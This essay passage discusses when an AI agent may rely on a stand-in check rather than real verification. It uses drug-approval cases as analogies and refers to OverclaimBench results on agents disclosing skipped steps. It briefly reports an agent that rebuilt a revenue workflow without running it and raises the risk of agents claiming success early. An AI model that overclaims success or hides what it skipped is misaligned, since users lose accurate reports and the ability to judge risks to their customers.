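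There is less evidence for choosing the check in advance, and it comes from small experiments with agents that could run the tests while they worked. Aduhelm's approval is a warning from medicine about choosing the measure after seeing disappointing results, but a single case can't show how much harm the practice does.

The best evidence for arranging the real test before relying on a stand-in comes from medicine, where trials became harder to complete once the drugs were on sale. A company might similarly lose interest in testing an agent's repair after a week without problems. Nobody has measured how often this happens with agents' work.

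A stand-in check is acceptable only when real verification is unavailable. This condition follows from weighing the wait for a real check against the risk of error. If the real check takes a minute, even a small chance of error is reason enough to run it. The agent that rebuilt a revenue workflow without running it shows that agents need this condition in practice.

Whether to accept a stand-in check is the user's judgement. A company can use the check's error rate to decide whether to risk its customers' money, but the error rate doesn't give the agent the right to make that decision. Even the user's consent may not be enough when others bear the risk. For example, patients who want a drug early accept a danger to themselves, but if they avoid the trial, future patients may never learn whether the drug works.

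The advice to name a stand-in check's blind spots also rests partly on judgement, because OverclaimBench measured whether agents disclosed what they had skipped, but not whether disclosure helped users make better decisions.

Even when all six conditions hold, the agent should not report success before the real test. If the repair belongs to a validated class, the agent can include that class's record, for example by reporting that the repair passed the stand-in check and that all 60 audited repairs of the same kind worked. The FDA doesn't count a drug with accelerated approval as an "available therapy", so other companies can still seek approval for treatments that meet the same need. The company with the payment problem can likewise run the repair but keep the task open until someone has forced a timeout on the live service and counted the charges.
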